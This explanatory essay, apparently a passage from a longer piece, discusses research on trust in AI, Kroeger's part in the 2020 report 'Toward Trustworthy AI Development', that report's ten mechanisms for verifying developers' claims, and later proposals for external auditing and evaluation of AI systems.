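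The design leaves several other questions open. Every advertisement came with an explanation, so the study can't show that social explanations raise trust compared with no explanation. The technical explanation was also longer than the others and included the fact that the system took people's offline activity into account. Some participants may have understood it and disliked what they learned. Choosing an advertisement is also a minor decision compared with a diagnosis or a prison sentence, so the findings may not apply to those.

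The researchers also recognized that the wording alone moved the scores, because everyone saw fixed advertisements that had nothing to do with their own browsing. A false claim of certification might have worked as well as a true one. Kroeger had warned politicians against communicating before they act, and a company does much the same if it writes a reassuring sentence about its values without acting on them. Social explanations can support the "appropriate trust" the project wanted only if somebody makes sure they are true.

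### What later research says about trust in AI

The main claim of the 2022 paper, that "trust in AI" is not one thing, has since become common among researchers. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) make the same claim from psychology in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. They think the question of whether people trust AI should be replaced with "Trust which AI to do what?" They cite a global survey of 48,340 people in which respondents trusted AI for healthcare more than AI for managing staff. Other work they discuss suggests that performance matters more to people's trust in a map application, while morality matters more to their trust in an autonomous killer drone. The 2022 framework groups all of these systems under technology, so it needs these further distinctions.

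The newer research also supports the Partnership's point about use without trust. Everett and colleagues separate three things that surveys often mix up: how trustworthy a system seems, whether people are willing to rely on it, and whether they actually do. In one cross-cultural study, participants said they trusted moral advice from AI less than advice from humans, but they changed their judgments by similar amounts in response to both. People also sometimes say they trust a system and then don't use it. Everett and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether making a system easier to interpret increases trust. They also warn that developers could misuse certification labels to win trust they have not earned, a concern that applies directly to the certification message in Kroeger's experiment.

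Newer evidence suggests that users may now commonly have feelings of trust towards the technology itself, a combination that looked marginal in the framework. In 2022, Knowles and colleagues were unsure how far emotional trust could apply to a machine, since people do not normally expect a social relationship with one. Some philosophers go further and call trust in AI "conceptual nonsense", because a machine has no good will to rely on. But people do treat AI systems socially. Participants in another study that Everett and colleagues describe thought it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

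None of the six principles that Everett and colleagues propose is about trust in the company or the regulator behind a system. The AI & Trust Working Group at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute gives institutions a larger role. The group has 65 members, including Knowles, and describes trust as emerging through relationships between people, institutions and technologies. In its 2026 white paper, led by the media scholar Beth Coleman, the group maps how different disciplines understand trust, sets out six principles of its own for how trust forms and breaks, and argues that reliable performance alone is not enough. This is close to the position of the 2022 preprint, although Knowles's membership does not show that one influenced the other.

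Krueger, Riedl and colleagues reviewed more than 34,000 articles on trust of all kinds in *A call for transdisciplinary trust research in the artificial intelligence era* (2025). They reported that almost 99 percent left out the perspectives of developers, policymakers, the public and other stakeholders. This finding concerns who takes part in research, so it doesn't confirm that institutional trust is a neglected topic. They also observed, more usefully for Kroeger's purposes, that nobody yet knows whether people who judge an AI system are judging the system, the company that made it, or both. An experiment could begin to separate these by showing people the same system under different company names, with and without a regulator overseeing it.

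## What was Kroeger's part in the report on verifiable claims, and what does it propose?

Kroeger's paper with Knowles and Richards suggested that people affected by AI would mostly have to rely on whoever had checked it. Two years earlier, he had co-authored *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report about how such checking might work. It proposed ten ways to help outsiders test what AI developers say about their systems and their own conduct. The lead author, Miles Brundage, worked at the AI company OpenAI at the time.

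### What Kroeger's name on the report means

The report has 59 authors. Five of them (Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jasmine Wang, Haydn Belfield and Gretchen Krueger) led the writing and share equal credit. The others appear "roughly in order of contribution", and Kroeger is 43rd overall. Readers can easily confuse him with two other authors, Gretchen Krueger and David Krueger.

According to a note on the first page, everyone listed as an author contributed "substantive ideas and/or work", which could be writing, research or review for one or more sections. Some also contributed through a workshop or later discussions. For everyone except the lead authors, "inclusion as author does not imply endorsement of all aspects of the report". Kroeger therefore made a substantive contribution, but he may have only reviewed one section, and he may have disagreed with other sections.

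Neither the report's main text nor the authors' account of how they wrote it identifies Kroeger's contribution. He is not among the 35 people listed as attending the April 2019 workshop in San Francisco that began the project. He may have joined after the first round of writing, when the lead authors tried to recruit people with expertise the workshop had lacked. Four authors gave the Partnership on AI as an affiliation, and the glossary recommends the 2019 review of trust research that Kroeger had helped to evaluate. He may therefore have come to the project through the Partnership, but no document shows this.

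There is no evidence that Kroeger wrote the passages on trust, although trust was his subject, and they cite none of his own articles. While writing the report, the authors narrowed its focus from trust in AI development to verifiable claims about it, and they disclaimed any "novel contributions to the theory of trust". They use "trust" to mean confidence in another party's claims that has been gained through evidence. Kroeger's 2012 article had put more weight on what people do when they don't have enough evidence.

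### From principles to claims

By 2020 more than 80 organizations working on AI had published ethics principles. These were not binding, and outsiders could seldom tell whether a company was following them, which led to accusations of "ethics washing". Brundage and colleagues compared the situation with flying, arguing that passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, not because of the company's publicity about safety. They added in a footnote that recent crashes had shown how much vigilance even these safeguards need.

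They define a verifiable claim as a statement that could turn out to be false and for which people can present evidence and arguments. Their examples of developers' promises range from "we will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" to "we will act in a way that aligns with society's interests". An auditor could check the first against the company's records, but it is hard to think of a record that would disprove the second.

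The report calls for evidence partly for the sake of the people AI affects and partly because developers compete. A company that can't tell whether its rivals are testing carefully has a reason to cut its own testing to keep up. If companies could check on each other, they could all be more careful without falling behind.

### The ten mechanisms

The authors sorted their proposals into three categories: institutions, software and hardware. Some mechanisms already existed in 2020 and needed extending, while others were new.

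| Group | Mechanism | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | Whether a developer's claims match its confidential records and systems |
| | Red team exercises | Whether the developer has had people attack its system to find weaknesses |
| | Bias and safety bounties | Whether members of the public can find faults when the developer pays them for it |
| | Sharing of AI incidents | Which failures have already happened, and so what to ask a developer about |
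| Software | Audit trails | What the developer and the system did, step by step, before an accident |
| | Interpretability | Whether a model works internally in the way its developer describes |
| | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Who can see the data behind a model, and what they can learn from it |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Whether a chip ran the promised program and kept the data sealed off |
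| | High-precision compute measurement | How much computing power a project used |
| | Computing support for academia | Whether researchers with no financial stake get the results a company reports |

Several of these proposals work best together. For example, if an auditor finds that a company owns far more computing power than it reported using, she can ask what else it has been building. An audit trail, which resembles an aircraft's flight recorder, gives her records to consult.

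Getting companies to share incidents is harder, because the company that admits a failure bears the embarrassment while everyone else learns from it. The report suggests that a neutral third party could collect reports and remove the names. It also notes that publishing some incidents doesn't show that a company has published them all.

A company can prove a claim about privacy and still mislead people. One privacy technique, differential privacy, adds random noise to data, which the report illustrates with a survey. Each respondent flips a coin. On heads she answers truthfully, and on tails she flips again and lets the second flip decide her answer. Nobody can tell whether any particular "yes" is true. But if *p* is the share of people whose true answer is yes, the share who say yes will be about *q* = *p*/2 + 1/4, so the researcher can estimate *p* as 2*q* − 1/2. If 40 percent say yes,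 the true figure is about 30 percent.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about whether a particular person's record is in the data. The authors point out that it does not guarantee that the data will reveal nothing about her. If a survey shows that most people in her profession have a certain illness, others may draw conclusions about her even if she never took part. A customer who reads "your data is private" may therefore expect more protection than differential privacy provides.

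Hardware protection also has drawbacks. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a chip where a program can run without the rest of the computer reading its data. In one experiment cited in the report, training a model inside an enclave took about 5 percent longer, and the model's accuracy fell from 92.4 to 90.8 percent. The larger obstacle in 2020 was that enclaves existed on general-purpose chips, while developers were increasingly using specialized ones.

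### Third-party auditing

An audit is a structured check of an organization's conduct against principles, rules or norms. A third-party auditor is independent of the organization. Developers have some good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting personal data or keeping a dangerous system from people who would misuse it, but they can use the same reasons to avoid scrutiny. A third-party auditor can address this problem by examining the confidential material and sharing only the conclusion with everyone else.

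*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* describes four forms of auditing. An independent body could conduct audits backed by the government's power to punish, government agencies could conduct them entirely on their own, or private expert organizations could do so. In the weakest form, a company audits itself and chooses which results to publish.

The authors recommended that a coalition of interested parties set up a task force on how to conduct and fund AI audits, because there were no established techniques or best practices for them. They left open whether developers, the wider industry or taxpayers should pay. One option was a "regulatory market", in which a government sets an outcome, such as a certain level of safety, and private organizations compete to design and run the oversight that achieves it. The authors wanted private auditing to complement government regulation, not replace it.

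### What an audit lets different people check

Suppose a developer announces that outside auditors tested its new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and found that it gave no significant help. (This example is only an illustration. It comes neither from Kroeger nor from the 2020 report.)

The report's appendix describes a method that safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power use to separate a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects them. Here the claim is that the model gives no significant help, and the evidence is the test results. The argument is that the auditors tried hard enough that a determined criminal would do no better.

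A regulator with the legal power to demand documents can check much of this. It can confirm that the auditors tested the version the company released rather than an earlier one. It can read the logs, find out who set the pass mark and when, and ask whether the company was allowed to edit the findings. It can also look for less favorable audits the company left out, or pay a second team to repeat the tests. The argument is harder to check, because even if skilled testers fail to get dangerous help from a model in two weeks, someone with a year to spend might succeed.

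An ordinary user can check very little. She can read the announcement, confirm that the auditing firm exists, and look for a summary of its work. She lacks the expertise to repeat the tests, and publishing them in full might help the people they are meant to stop. She also can't tell whether the model answering her questions is the one the auditors examined.

With the audit, she no longer has to take the developer's word about the danger, but she has to trust the auditors to be competent and honest. If she knows nothing about them, she has to trust whoever appointed or supervises them. This is an improvement if the auditors have less to gain from a favorable result than the developer does. The improvement may be small if the developer chose them, pays them and may hire them again.

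She also doesn't need to investigate every layer of supervision, just as patients don't need to investigate how surgeons are licensed. But licensing works partly because people harmed by a bad surgeon complain, and courts and journalists then take an interest. A careless test for biological weapons may produce no complaints for years, so the public is much less likely to find out which auditors are careless.

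### Trusting the auditors

In their 2022 preprint, Knowles and colleagues, including Kroeger, observed that people had proposed audits as a way to create trust in AI, and that the research community was now "wrestling with how to instill trust in the audits themselves". They also reported other people's concern that audits might create trust that a system does not deserve, because an auditor who relies on statistical measures of fairness may approve a system and so discourage people from asking about deeper inequalities.

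"Toward Trustworthy AI Development", the 2020 report, gives reasons to think that auditors can be both independent and accountable. It calls for governments, civil society and others to hold auditors to account, and says reputation should help, because companies in financial accounting prefer auditors whom investors believe. It also discusses licensing, but questions whether one license could cover so varied a field and suggests that a narrower one might work.

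The comparison with accounting also shows a weakness in relying on an auditor's reputation. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved Enron's accounts for years before Enron collapsed in 2001. The scandal destroyed Andersen, but only after investors had lost their money. An auditor that wrongly clears a dangerous AI model might also lose its reputation only after the harm is done, so in such a case it matters more that the auditor is independent and supervised from the start.

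*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* acknowledges several limits of verification in its conclusion. Narrow claims are easier to verify than the broad ones people care about, so an auditor can confirm a model's score on one safety test much more easily than she can confirm that the model is safe. Verifiable claims may also go unchecked, because customers often choose convenience over their stated values. The report adds that the burden of demanding proof should not fall on customers anyway. Even when someone shows that a claim is false, the people it harmed may lack the political power to make the developer change anything. The report looks to regulation to address this last problem, and says that evidence can inform regulation but can't replace it.

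### Auditing and verification since 2020

By 2026 leading AI companies were proposing compulsory outside scrutiny, though nothing connects Kroeger with these proposals. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) called on governments to make developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators and disclose the results. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI models to airplanes and wanted governments to be able to block or reverse a release that failed to meet high safety standards. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, the framework would require each developer to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to it. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. This addresses a weakness of private auditing, because evaluators could no longer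 win work by being lenient, even if the developer still pays them. But much of what such a system needs does not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a rival proposal that OpenAI had published eight days earlier, found that most of the measurement methods, danger thresholds and assessor institutions the proposal relied on had yet to be built. Brundage and colleagues had called for a task force to start on much the same work six years before.

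Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that in September Anthropic permanently opened its safety practices to outside evaluators. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quoted Amodei's admission that, although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators who work inside the company with employee-like access are more likely to notice omissions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote in November that such evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He proposed legislation that would include outside testing, embedded evaluators, risk assessments and limits on the speed of development. A law would matter because a company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily. Until there is one, the best test of Anthropic's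 promise will be whether evaluators can publish unwelcome findings and keep their access.

Verification is harder between states because no authority above them can punish cheating. In an appendix on arms control, Brundage and colleagues explained that a state that can't see what its rivals are doing may assume they are cheating and start cheating too. They thought agreements were more likely to last when the line between permitted and forbidden weapons is clear, when a weapon's horror outweighs its military value, when states can check on each other, and when only a few states need to take part. AI meets some of these conditions poorly because it is widely available and the same system can have harmless and military uses. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can prevent misunderstandings, but each government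 chooses what to report, and the other side still needs a way to check those reports.
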